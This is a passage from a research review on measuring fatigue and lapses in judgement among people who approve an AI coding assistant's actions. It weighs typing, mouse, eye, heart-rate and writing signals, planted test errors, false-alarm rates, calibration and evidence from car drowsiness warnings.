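One study followed 70 employees of a large European technology company for seven weeks. Twice a day, software recorded their mouse movements for half an hour, and they then rated how pleasant and how alert they felt. Stressed people tended to move the mouse either fast with many corrections or slowly with few, so stress was related to the combination of speed and accuracy but not clearly to either alone. A large shift toward either pattern, by one standard deviation on both measures, multiplied the odds of stress by about 1.5. For someone with a 10% chance of being stressed, that is a rise to about 15%, which is far too small to justify interrupting anyone.

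Stress is also a poor stand-in for fatigue. Banholzer and colleagues counted people as stressed when they felt bad and highly alert, but sleepy people are not very alert. A detector built on their data could miss a drowsy developer and flag an alert one who is stressed about a deadline.

*Detecting stress in the office from how people type and click*, a laboratory study also from ETH Zurich, combined mouse and keyboard data from 90 people doing realistic office tasks, such as planning appointments. Some worked undisturbed. Others also had to take part in a job interview, and half of those were repeatedly interrupted by chat messages. Stressed participants made more typing errors, paused often but briefly, and moved the mouse further and less precisely. Typing and mouse behaviour were better predictors of how stressed people felt than heart rate was.

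Stressed people were less precise in the laboratory study, but in the company study they were slightly more likely to slow down and become more accurate. A detector that relied on imprecise movement to identify stress would have missed many of the stressed employees. ETH Zurich reported that its researchers had begun testing their laboratory model on Swiss employees at their workplaces, which is the kind of test a product would need.

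### Eyes

A camera pointed at the face can measure how long each blink lasts and how much of the time the eyelids are mostly closed. Both tend to increase with sleepiness, which is why carmakers use such cameras to monitor drivers. An eye tracker can estimate where a person is looking, how long the gaze rests there and how often it jumps back. Unlike typing data, these measures could show whether the developer looked at the command before approving it.

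Gaze is harder to interpret than eyelid closure. *From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same eye movements can reflect confusion, checking, curiosity, familiarity or planning. Someone who rereads a command three times may be too tired to take it in or reviewing it with unusual care.

Danry and colleagues built an assistant that uses gaze to find out what a reader is struggling with. Participants wore smart glasses that recorded the scene and their eye movements. Every half second, the system sent a language model an image with a dot marking the point of gaze, and the model noted the word or object the person was looking at. After the participant finished a passage, the model used these notes to infer which parts had been difficult, and the assistant offered help.

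In a study with 36 people, participants remembered more of what they had read with an assistant that used their gaze as well as the text than with one that had only the text. They also rated its analysis of their reading as more accurate, though some had trouble when it misread their gaze. The researchers instructed the assistant to express uncertainty and to check its guess with the reader before explaining anything. That precaution is sensible for fatigue too, but the study measured comprehension and did not test whether gaze reveals tiredness.

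### Heart rate and other wearable signals

Most smartwatches estimate the pulse by shining light into the skin and measuring how the reflection changes with each beat. Heart rate variability is how much the time between beats varies. Two people can both have an average heart rate of 60 beats per minute, one with beats almost exactly a second apart and the other with gaps ranging from 0.9 to 1.1 seconds. The nervous system adjusts these gaps in response to stress and rest, but also to exercise and breathing.

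*Applying a Smartwatch to Predict Work-related Fatigue for Emergency Healthcare Professionals* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested a smartwatch on 110 emergency clinicians in Taiwan, most of them nurses. The clinicians filled in a 20-item fatigue questionnaire before and after their shifts, which gave 1,542 usable records. The researchers counted a shift as fatiguing if the score rose by more than two standard deviations, or about 36 points on a scale from 20 to 100. Only 85 shifts (5.5%) met this strict definition.

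The researchers calculated 696 features, such as the highest heart rate in the last hour of the shift, and kept 31, most of them based on heart rate or blood pressure. The best model had an AUC of 0.838 on later shifts not used in training, but its sensitivity was only 39%. It flagged 16 of the 463 test shifts, 11 of them correctly, and missed the other 17 fatiguing shifts.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best model by its performance on the test data. When they lowered the threshold for fatigue to one standard deviation, the best AUC fell to 0.759. The watch seems to have recognised exceptionally draining shifts better than moderately tiring ones, and a nurse's shift involves far more physical work than a developer's afternoon. The ETH Zurich team also found heart rate less informative than typing. They attributed this to the fact that their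 comparison group also did office work, whereas earlier studies had often let that group relax.

### Why laboratory accuracy falls in offices

A classifier trained on many features from few people can learn patterns that appear in its training data only by chance. Liu's model scored a perfect AUC of 1 on the shifts used to train it, and the researchers raised the concern that it had overfitted, or partly memorised its examples. Acien's study had 14 participants, so one unusual typist makes up 7% of the sample. Its detector separated rested typing from typing after being woken clearly in some people but poorly in others, whose typing hardly changed. A new user can't tell from an average score which group she belongs to.

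Testing a model on people who also supplied its training data hides this problem. Liu and colleagues divided their records by date, so the same clinician could appear in both the training and test data, and the model could benefit from having learned how that clinician's heart usually behaves during a hard shift. That is a fair test for a product that first collects weeks of labelled data from each user, but a poor guide to how it would perform on its first day or at another hospital.

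Participants also differ from the people a company would want to monitor. Banholzer and colleagues invited 496 employees, and only 71 agreed to take part. Those who did not take part may be busier, more stressed or more worried about surveillance. If an employer made monitoring software compulsory, some people might also change their behaviour, for instance by moving the mouse during a pause to avoid looking idle.

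A detector trained on self-reports reproduces their errors, and mood and personality also affect the answers. Two equally sleepy users may rate themselves 7 and 5 on the Karolinska scale, which is probably why Natnithikarat's model did much better with changes than with raw scores.

The developer may type slowly for reasons other than fatigue, such as a sore wrist, a new keyboard or a difficult bug to describe. In the Lithuanian copying study, everyone typed the same text at each time of day, so the difficulty stayed the same, but in ordinary work the task changes every few minutes. Comparing the developer's typing with her own baseline does not solve this problem, because it shows that her typing has changed but not why.

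Mistaking illness for fatigue is a particularly sensitive error. Acien and colleagues cite research that uses typing patterns to help detect Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis. A fatigue detector could therefore repeatedly flag someone who is rested but ill, and a typing log collected to suggest breaks could reveal a medical condition to an employer.

### What each product could collect

A chat window, an editor plug-in and an operating system have access to very different parts of a user's behaviour. The table shows what each could normally collect if the user has given any required permission.

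| Signal | Chat window in a browser | Editor plug-in | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press and release times | Yes, within its own page | Usually only the times at which text changes | Yes, in all programs |
| Corrections | Yes, in the message box | Yes, in open files | Yes, in all programs |
| Mouse speed, path and pauses | Yes, within its own page | Mostly no | Yes, across the whole screen |
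| Blinks, eyelid closure and gaze | With a camera | Usually only through a separate program | With a camera or eye tracker |
| Heart rate and its variability | Only through a linked device or account | Only through a linked device or account | Through a paired watch |

Recording key timings in a browser is easy. TypeNet used typing data from 168,000 volunteers who filled in a web questionnaire on their own computers. System-wide recording gives a fuller picture but is far more intrusive. Banholzer and colleagues could not get access to keystrokes because of privacy concerns. They also withheld their raw mouse data, since mouse movements can identify a person and may reveal a password entered on an on-screen keyboard.

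The developer's session would provide little typing data. Claude Code can run in a terminal, a text-only window that normally passes on the characters typed but not when each key is released, so hold times would be missing. She also types little while approving commands. Acien's detector needs 150 keystrokes for one sample and more than three samples to reach its best accuracy. If each approval takes one key press, it could take 150 approvals to collect the first sample.

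## Signals from what users write and approve

An assistant already has a user's messages and her answers to its prompts, so it can study both without keystroke timings. A large study of emergency doctors found faint signs of fatigue in their wording, but such signs are of little use once an AI assistant drafts the text. Changes in how a user reviews work are easier to measure, though growing skill or well-founded trust can produce the same changes. The most direct test of her judgement is to plant a known error and see whether she catches it.

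### Fatigue in emergency doctors' notes

Chao-Chun Hsu, Ziad Obermeyer and Chenhao Tan trained a model to recognise tired doctors from their notes about patients. Their study, *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue* (2025), appeared in *Nature Communications* and used data from 129,228 emergency visits. According to TechTarget's *Machine learning unlocks insights into physician fatigue*, the notes came from 60 doctors over 11,592 shifts at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham between 2010 and 2012.

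Nobody had measured how tired the doctors were, so the researchers used workload as the label. They counted a doctor as probably tired if she had worked on at least five of the past seven days, including the current one, and as rested if this was her first shift in seven days. The label therefore reflects fatigue that builds up over a week, whereas the developer's fatigue has built up over six hours.

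The team's preprint, *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue* (2023), suggests that the signal is weak, although the published abstract describes the model as accurate on notes it had not seen in training. The preprint reports an AUC of 60.1%, compared with 50% for guessing and 72% for the typing detector of Acien and colleagues. Its model classified 57.2% of notes correctly when half came from each group. The same 60 doctors also wrote the training notes, so the model might do worse on a new doctor. A signal this weak can reveal differences across thousands of notes, but it is of very little use for judging whether a particular person is tired on a given afternoon.

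The researchers then checked whether the model's scores reflected fatigue in general or only busy weeks. Its scores were also higher for notes from overnight shifts and from periods with many patients, although the label included neither. In the preprint, scores rose with the number of patients a doctor had already seen on the same shift, which is the closest parallel to the developer's sixth hour.

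Unlike the typing studies, this one compared its fatigue score with the quality of decisions, measured by the yield of testing for heart attack, or the share of tests that find one. Yield was 19% lower for each standard deviation increase in predicted fatigue. If 100 tests normally found ten heart attacks, 100 tests by doctors whose notes scored one standard deviation higher would find about eight. A low yield means doctors tested more people who did not need testing, but does not show how many heart attacks they missed.

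The University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor's Notes Reveal When They're Tired?* reports that each note's fatigue score tracked the yield of testing more closely than the number of recent shifts did. That would make wording a better guide than hours worked, but the evidence is thin. The preprint found an 18% drop in yield, based on 1,017 tested patients, and the standard error implies a range from about 1% to 35%.

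Differences between patients may also explain part of the link. Someone with vague, common symptoms may get a formulaic note and also be unlikely to have a heart attack, however alert the doctor is. The researchers adjusted for the main complaint, age, sex and race, but a note describes much more about a patient.

Hsu and his colleagues argue that the score can measure fatigue better than the label used to train it. Let Y be recent workload and Δ everything else that tires a doctor, such as a bad night. If only fatigue affects the wording, a model trained to predict Y from the text will in the simplest case produce

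score = k (Y + Δ), where k = Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(Δ)).

A doctor who slept badly before her first shift of the week would then get a high score. That score would be an error according to the label, even though she is tired.

However, the patient also affects a note's wording. Hsu and colleagues leave patient characteristics out of the formula because they are unrelated to workload. But a bad night's sleep is also unrelated to workload, and the argument depends on the score reflecting it. The score could also reflect anything else that makes a note look formulaic, including patient characteristics.

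The preprint contains a likely example. Notes about Black patients scored higher for fatigue than notes about white patients, by more than twice the average difference between overnight and other notes. For Hispanic patients, the gap was nearly four times that difference. The doctors' recent workload did not vary with the patient's race, so the doctors may have paid these patients less attention, or the score may partly measure something other than fatigue. A detector for software developers could similarly respond to the kind of bug the user describes.

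### Why tired writing is more predictable

The feature most strongly related to workload was how predictable the notes were. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. If it gives the words that actually appear the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the text's perplexity is

perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) × (log₂ p₁ + … + log₂ p_N)).

Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to a language model. If the model gave every word a probability of one quarter, perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. The doctors with heavy workloads wrote notes with lower perplexity, though the correlation in the preprint was only −0.09.

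The researchers suggest that tired doctors record fewer details specific to each patient. For example, a tired doctor might write "Reports chest pain, denies shortness of breath" but leave out that the pain began while the patient was carrying a sofa upstairs. Doctors with heavy workloads also used fewer words such as "think" and "believe", referred to themselves less often, and used more words that express certainty, such as "clear" and "never".

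The developer might similarly write "fix it" instead of explaining which test failed and what she expected. One regular AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said they wrote long prompts when they were thinking and short ones when they were not. The researchers point out that a short prompt can also be an efficient way to specify a task. A developer who has just spent an hour explaining the problem has good reason to write "now do the same for the other file".

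### When an assistant drafts the text

Notes written by language models scored 74% higher on predicted fatigue than notes written by doctors, even though software does not get tired. The detector treats likely words as a sign of fatigue, and language models generate text by choosing likely next words.

The preprint's test made a high score almost inevitable, because the researchers used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, both to write the patient's history and to measure its predictability. The score was much higher when GPT-2 always chose the most likely word than when it sampled from several. The 74% seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the preprint puts the sampled AI text 8% above the average score and the doctors' own text 66% below it.

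The pattern is probably not limited to GPT-2. *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* found that AI-written records of psychiatric cases were more repetitive and used a less varied vocabulary than doctors' records of the same cases.

Wording is therefore not a usable signal of fatigue when an assistant drafts the text. If the developer asks Claude to write an incident report at nine in the morning, a detector like this one could flag her as tired before she has done any work. The doctors wrote their notes between 2010 and 2012, without such help.

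A detector could ignore everything the assistant wrote, but it could not identify passages the user had pasted from another assistant. It would also have little text left to analyse, since a developer who is mostly approving commands may type only "yes" and "try again" for an hour, whereas the emergency notes averaged 328 words.

### Asking a language model to judge

An assistant could read the conversation and judge whether the user seems tired. No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have checked such judgements of ordinary chat against an independent measure of tiredness. The preprint by Hsu and colleagues includes an older test in which Vicuna-7B, a small open model, read 1,000 pairs of notes and tried to pick the one written by the more fatigued doctor. It was right 53.2% of the time. Current models are far more capable, so that result is weak evidence of what they could do.

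The closest recent test examined whether models give consistent answers when they process the same material repeatedly. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, had three models rate the emotions, engagement and other states of people in 15 call-centre conversations. Each model processed the same 552 segments four times, with both the audio and a transcript. Only 31 of 213 measures met the researchers' criteria for reliability.

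If a model's rating changes when the recording stays the same, a change during a live session may not reflect any change in the user. The test used GPT-4o audio and two versions of Gemini Flash, which are no longer current. Newer models may be more consistent, but a consistent model can still give the same wrong answer every time.

Two other recent projects also leave the question open. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) found no significant link between the wording of students' short texts and how long they slept. In *RecalibrateGPT*, Wani (2026) built a chat interface to reduce "AI fatigue" and tried it with 12 people. Its buttons can, for example, summarise the conversation or bring it back to its original goal, but the user has to decide when to press them. Wani leaves it to future work to detect when users need them.

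### Review time, disagreement and requests for evidence

How a user responds to the assistant's work may reveal more about her fatigue than how she writes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for three changes: review time that no longer increases with complexity, a falling rate of disagreement, and fewer requests for evidence when the stakes rise. They give no formulas, but a product could calculate all three from a session log. The figures below are invented for the developer's session, which has 50 prompts an hour, five of them high-stakes.

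| Signal | Calculation | First hour | Sixth hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time against complexity | Extra seconds of review ÷ extra words, comparing 40-word with 5-word commands | (12.5 − 2.0) ÷ 35 = 0.30 | (1.75 − 1.40) ÷ 35 = 0.01 |
| Disagreement | Commands rejected or edited ÷ all commands | 6 ÷ 50 = 12% | 1 ÷ 50 = 2% |
| Requests for evidence | Share of high-stakes prompts on which she asked a question, opened a file or ran a test, minus the share for routine prompts | 4/5 − 9/45 = 60 points | 1/5 − 9/45 = 0 points |

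The review-time calculation allows for people getting faster as they learn a project. The developer may answer every prompt sooner, but a long command should still take her longer than a short one, and by the sixth hour there is hardly any difference. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a 40-word command takes ten seconds to read, so she can't have read all of it in 1.75 seconds. Skill could also explain this, since she may recognise a long command at a glance after seeing it twenty times. A fairer calculation would use only commands that are new to her.

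There is some evidence that review time matters. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not reveal. The programmers caught and fixed 28 of 71 defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went to fixing the defect rather than reviewing the code.

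Their confidence gave almost no indication of whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better indicator, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

The successful reviewers also spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking. A detector that treats long pauses as a sign of fatigue could therefore flag the most careful people. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successful reviewers from unsuccessful ones. The study shows how careful review differs from careless review, but it did not measure fatigue, so it can't show how either changes when people get tired.

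The rate of disagreement is hard to interpret because disagreements are rare. At Claude Code's overall rejection rate of 3%, about one in five runs of 50 prompts would contain no rejections by chance alone. Even a real drop in disagreement may reflect justified trust, for instance if the assistant has learned from the user's earlier corrections.

Mitchell and colleagues support this signal with a study of computer alerts in medicine, but its findings suggest an effect of repetition more than tiredness. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed the responses of 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats.

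The amount of work made no clear difference, but Ancker and colleagues measured it in patients and visits per year, which cannot show whether a clinician was tired at the end of a day. Inattentive clinicians dismiss the computer's warnings, while inattentive developers approve the computer's actions, so a product should track how often users give whichever answer takes the least effort.

Requests for evidence are a more specific signal, because a careful reviewer should ask for more evidence when a mistake would be serious. In her sixth hour, the developer still checked a fifth of the routine prompts, but she checked the high-stakes ones no more often than that. She saw only five high-stakes prompts each hour, and a drop from four checks to one would happen by chance about one time in ten.

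She may also have had less need to ask, for example if the later commands reused a script she had already inspected. Asking for evidence also does not guarantee a useful check. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some programmers ran generic tests that could not reveal the defect, and others misread evidence that revealed it.

Easier work could change all three measures at once. If the developer spent the morning redesigning a database and the afternoon renaming files, she would rightly review faster, object less and ask fewer questions. A product would have to compare similar tasks, and a single session may not contain enough of them.

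Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it. An employee who knows her manager sees her review times can wait ten seconds before approving a command she has not read.

### Planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Planted errors come closest to measuring judgement because the right answer is known in advance. The developer may approve a command in two seconds because she is skilled, but skill cannot explain why she approves the deletion of customer records she meant to keep.

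The catch rate is the share of planted errors that the user catches. A product also needs to count how often the user rejects safe commands, because someone who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. Suppose the developer catches three of four planted errors in the morning and one of four in the late afternoon. With so few errors, a drop that large would happen by chance about one time in four.

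Reliable results for one person take much longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30% in the share of planted errors she catches, a product would need about 40 planted errors in each period. At eight a day, that would take two working weeks. The results would indicate something about how she usually reviews in the afternoon, but not whether she is fit to approve the command she is currently reviewing.

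A single miss is even weaker evidence of tiredness. In Anthropic's test, testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands early on and 95% after many prompts, so a miss was only about 1.14 times as likely late in a session as early in it. A miss is good evidence that the reviewer's approval offers little protection, but it does little to show that a rest would help. The innocent explanations also differ from those for the other signals. The error may have been too subtle, or the user may never have had the knowledge to spot it.

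The time required depends on the work. A false command in a permission prompt takes seconds to read, but a hidden defect in code can take minutes to find. If each one added five minutes, roughly the difference in time between caught and missed defects in the programming study, four a day would add 20 minutes.

The product must also ensure that a planted error does no harm if the user misses it. This is easy with a false permission prompt, as in Anthropic's test, but an error planted in code or a report is harder to contain because the user may copy it elsewhere before the product removes it.

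The damage to trust may be larger, although none of these studies measured it. A permission prompt is useful only if it shows the command that will run. A developer who knows that some prompts are fake has to question every one, and may dismiss a real danger as another test. Telling users beforehand that tests will occur and identifying each one immediately afterwards would limit the deception but not remove this doubt.

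Testing people can also change how well they review. In the programming study, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they caught and fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the increase. They also caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, but they suggest that noticing an error makes people briefly more careful. That would be welcome in practice, but a second planted error soon after the first would then overstate how well the user normally reviews.

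Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested an automated checker of answers that an AI model drew from databases. Some of its checks caught every planted error of the kind they were designed for, and the others caught 70% to 90%. But the checker stopped only 43.7% of the model's real wrong answers. Human reviewers may not show the same gap, but whoever plants the errors can only include kinds of mistake they have thought of. Reusing the assistant's past mistakes would make the test more realistic.

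## Testing a detector and counting its false alarms

A detector can classify most users correctly and still be wrong about most of those it interrupts if unimpaired users greatly outnumber impaired ones, as they probably do in office work. Before a detector interrupts anyone, its makers need to know how many of its alarms will be false and how much harm a false one does.

### How many alarms are false

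Suppose a detector checks 1,000 people once each during a work session, and 100 of them are impaired. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 70%, close to the results for Acien and colleagues' typing detector. It flags 70 of the 100 impaired users, but also 270 of the 900 unimpaired ones. Only 70 of its 340 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of about 21%.

If p is the base rate, or the share of users who are impaired, the general formula is

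predictive value = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

Better sensitivity would help little. A detector that caught all 100 impaired users but kept its 70% specificity would have a predictive value of only 27%. Raising specificity to 95% instead would cut false alarms from 270 to 45 and lift the predictive value to about 61%.

| Impaired users per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Predictive value |
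|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70% | 70% | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| 100 | 70% | 70% | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| 100 | 70% | 95% | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| 20 | 70% | 95% | 14 | 49 | 22% |

The first row resembles a laboratory study in which half of the samples come from tired people. The same detector's alarms would be correct 70% of the time there and 21% of the time in the office. None of the studies of AI-assisted work described so far measured the base rate, so nobody knows yet which row applies to the developer and her colleagues.

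Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a detector checks an unimpaired user eight times in a day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. To keep the daily chance at 5%, each check would need a specificity of about 99.4%.

This calculation assumes that the eight checks are independent, which is unlikely. A developer with a sore wrist may type slowly all day and set off the detector every time. In the extreme case, 5% of unimpaired users would get eight false alarms each and the rest none. The average would still be 0.4 false alarms per user, but those few users would find the detector very irritating.

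Waiting for two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. If the checks were independent, it would interrupt fewer than 2% of unimpaired users in a day. But a detector with 70% sensitivity would then flag an impaired user on two consecutive checks only 49% of the time. Waiting also would not help the developer with the sore wrist.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

Let q be the probability that a user is impaired, given the detector's result. Interrupting an impaired user brings a net benefit B, and interrupting an unimpaired one costs C. The expected gain from interrupting is

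qB − (1 − q)C,

which is positive when

q > C / (B + C).

Suppose a needless interruption wastes 3 minutes and a warranted one saves a net 12. The threshold is then 3/15, or 20%, and the detector's predictive value of 21% is barely above it. Its 70 correct alarms save 840 minutes and its 270 false ones waste 810, for a gain of 30 minutes across 1,000 sessions, or less than two seconds per session.

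If a needless interruption wastes 5 minutes because the user loses her train of thought, the threshold rises to 5/17, or 29%. The same detector then wastes 510 minutes more than it saves. The version with 95% specificity would still save a net 615 minutes.

These minutes are invented. B is the hardest to estimate because it depends on whether people take the advice and whether it helps. Its 12 minutes might be 15 saved by avoiding mistakes, minus 3 lost to the interruption. If half of the users ignored the advice but still lost the 3 minutes, B would fall to 4.5 and the threshold would double to 40%.

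The threshold also depends on what the user is about to do. Before the developer deletes customer records, a needless pause might waste one minute, and a warranted one might prevent an average loss worth 99 minutes. The threshold is then 1%. Of the 660 users the 70% detector does not flag, 30 are impaired, or 4.5%, so under this rule the assistant would interrupt them too, and the detector's result would not affect the decision.

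A detector is therefore useful only when the threshold lies between the probabilities of impairment for unflagged and flagged users, here 4.5% and 21%. If the threshold is lower, the product should pause everyone before that action. If it is higher, the product should not use this detector to interrupt anyone.

### How to run the test

Developers should test a detector on people whose data did not train it, and they should set the alarm threshold before they see the test results. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which governs drowsiness warnings in new vehicles, requires at least ten test drivers who had no part in developing the system. It also recommends muting the warnings during the test, because a warning could change how sleepy the driver is before the next measurement. An assistant's detector could run silently for several weeks while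 its developers compare its alarms with users' performance.

The label should come from performance rather than the self-ratings that several earlier studies used. The driving-simulator study *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents* looked at obstructive sleep apnoea (OSA), a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. It linked accidents to objectively measured drowsiness but not to how sleepy people said they were. The paper notes that some people underreport their symptoms because they worry about work or legal consequences. Employees might do the same if their employer were testing a detector on them.

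Researchers already test eye-closure detectors against task performance. The studies in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* checked whether eye closure coincided with lapses on the psychomotor vigilance test and similar tests. Lapses are a better label than self-ratings, but someone who presses a button promptly may still approve a bad command. For approval work, missed planted errors are a more relevant label.

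Planted errors are too infrequent to show whether one person is impaired on a given afternoon, but a detector's makers can pool results from many people to test whether it works. Suppose users catch 60% of planted errors when they are not flagged as fatigued and 50% when they are. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the makers would need just under 400 planted errors in each condition. A hundred users could supply them if each saw four while flagged and four while unflagged.

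Most detectors also need a personal baseline. The developer might normally spend 12 seconds reviewing a long, unfamiliar command, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, while a colleague spends 7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2. A six-second review is two standard deviations below her average but only half a standard deviation below the colleague's. A detector with one cut-off for everyone would treat the two reviews alike.

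The baseline should cover several days and similar tasks. If the detector took its baseline from a single morning after a bad night, it would treat the developer's tired behaviour as normal. It would also miss a user who is always short of sleep, since her behaviour never changes. The EU rule allows car systems a "learning phase" to adapt to the driver, and excludes up to 30 minutes of it from the pass mark. An office product would need longer because the work varies more, and its makers should report its error rate during a new user's first days separately.

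Average error rates can hide much worse results for some groups. Suppose 36 of the 45 false alarms in the earlier example go to 90 users who have a disability and type with an adapted keyboard. Their false-alarm rate is 40%, while everyone else's is about 1%. Older users may type differently when tired, and people writing in a second language may send short, formulaic messages at any hour. Night-shift workers are a harder case because they are more likely to be sleepy, so a detector may learn to flag everyone who works at night.

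*Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Euro NCAP, a European car-safety rating programme, checks whether driver monitoring works for people of different ages, sexes and skin tones, and with different eyewear. The EU rules don't explicitly require this. A test of an AI assistant's fatigue detector should report sensitivity, specificity and calibration by age, disability, language and shift pattern. Each group also has to be large enough, because even if 60 unimpaired users produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate for their group could be as high as about 5%.

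### Calibration

The rule for interrupting compares a probability with a threshold, so the probability has to be accurate. A detector is well calibrated if, among all the users to whom it assigns a 30% chance of impairment, about 30% are impaired. A detector can rank users well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every estimate from a calibrated detector would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but a user with a 30% chance of impairment would be assigned 15% and fall below a 20% threshold.

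A model of fatigue in factory workers ranked people fairly well but gave inaccurate probabilities. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Concurrent Screening of Elevated Work-Related Fatigue*, used overtime records, blood pressure, reported sleep and other routine data from 314 employees of an electronics manufacturer in Taiwan. The better of their two models had an AUC of 0.77. To check its probabilities, they fitted a correction, which works out as

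log-odds of fatigue = 0.78 + 1.64 × log-odds of the model's estimate.

A well-calibrated model would have values of 0 and 1 instead of 0.78 and 1.64. Taken at face value, the correction turns an estimate of 10% into about 6% and an estimate of 40% into about 53%. The model's estimates were not extreme enough at either end. Of the 47 workers with an estimated fatigue probability of 55% or more, 78.7% were fatigued.

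The correction fits mid-range estimates poorly. It would turn estimates between 28% and 55% into probabilities of at least 32%, but only 28.2% of the 85 workers in that range were fatigued. Chance may explain some of the gap. Even so, another company could not safely copy the correction. Wang and Chen call for local recalibration and tests in other organisations before anyone uses the thresholds.

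At a threshold of 28%, the model raised 61 correct alarms and 71 false ones, a predictive value of 46%. That figure depends heavily on the base rate, which the researchers fixed at about 25% by counting the top quarter of questionnaire scores as fatigued. In a workforce where 10% were fatigued, the same sensitivity (78%) and specificity (70%) would give a predictive value of only 22%. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same data they used to evaluate it, so 46% may be too high even for this company.

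The model would be of little use during a single session because its most influential input was overtime worked two to six months earlier. The data also did not show who worked rotating or night shifts, so the researchers could not check whether those workers received more false alarms.

### Drowsiness warnings in cars

Fatigue warnings in vehicles provide some of the best evidence on what happens when a detector interrupts people. Carmakers have fitted them for many years. The EU has required them in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars, vans, buses and trucks since July 2024, except those with a top speed of 70 km/h or less.

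The EU rule uses the Karolinska scale as its reference. A system must warn the driver at level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may do so at level 7. During testing, drivers rate their sleepiness about every five minutes once they begin to feel sleepy. The system passes if its average sensitivity is above 40%, or 35% for tests on open roads, so it can miss more than half of drowsy episodes and still pass. It also passes if the manufacturer shows that the lower end of a 90% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 20%.

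The scoring makes even 40% easier to reach than it sounds. A warning counts as correct if the driver's rating just before or after it is at least 7, but a missing warning generally counts as a miss only if the rating reaches 8. The pass mark also sets no limit on false alarms, so a system that beeped every five minutes would score 100%, although it would breach a general requirement to minimise errors.

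Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol recommends no more than one false drowsiness alert per two hours of driving and a detection rate of at least 40%, according to Deans and colleagues. A detector within that false-alert limit could give the developer three false alerts in six hours.

Drivers report many false alarms. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) surveyed 3,475 US owners of cars with a camera that watches for distraction and drowsiness. Among those who used the system, 37% had received a drowsiness alert in the previous 30 days. Of these, 81% said it had alerted them when they were not drowsy, and 12% said it had done so when they were about to fall asleep.

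Some of them may have been sleepier than they realised, but frequent false alarms are likely because drowsiness is rare at the wheel. The researchers cite a large study of everyday driving that found visible drowsiness in less than 2% of driving segments. At a base rate of 2%, even a detector with 95% specificity would be wrong in nearly four out of five alarms, as the last row of the table shows.

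Most owners accepted the system anyway. Seventy percent wanted it again, and only 4% had turned it off in their profile settings, most often because it gave too many alerts. Acceptance may be lower among owners in general, since only 1.7% of those invited completed the survey. The system also warns about distraction, which is much more common than drowsiness, so its popularity does not show that people would keep an alert for drowsiness alone.

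Users also have trouble noticing when a detector misses something. Only 9% of owners thought the Subaru system had failed to alert them when it could have. But in track tests by Monash University, the system detected only about 10% of severe driving impairment events and had a false-alarm rate of 33%, according to *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), an article by the Australian motoring organisation NRMA. An AI company that relied on user complaints could similarly overestimate how many impaired users its detector catches.

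### Do the warnings prevent crashes?

There is reasonable evidence that warnings make drowsy people drive more safely, but very little that they prevent crashes. In *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program*, a US government report first published in 2022, Brown, Gasper and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive a simulator twice between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. with one of six kinds of drowsiness alert. These drivers kept a steadier speed and lane position than drivers without alerts, but their rate of drowsy lane departures was only marginally lower.

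The strongest results come from a randomised trial of Australian fleet drivers. The NRMA reports that alarms from Guardian, a camera system that detects eyelid closure, reduced fatigue events by 55% and hard braking by 48%. Alarms from a second device, Optalert, cut critical drowsiness events by more than half, and drivers using it chose to nap more often. The alarm systems probably also counted the fatigue events, so the fall in hard braking is more convincing evidence of safer driving. The drivers' employers may have given them more support than a private motorist or a freelance developer would get.

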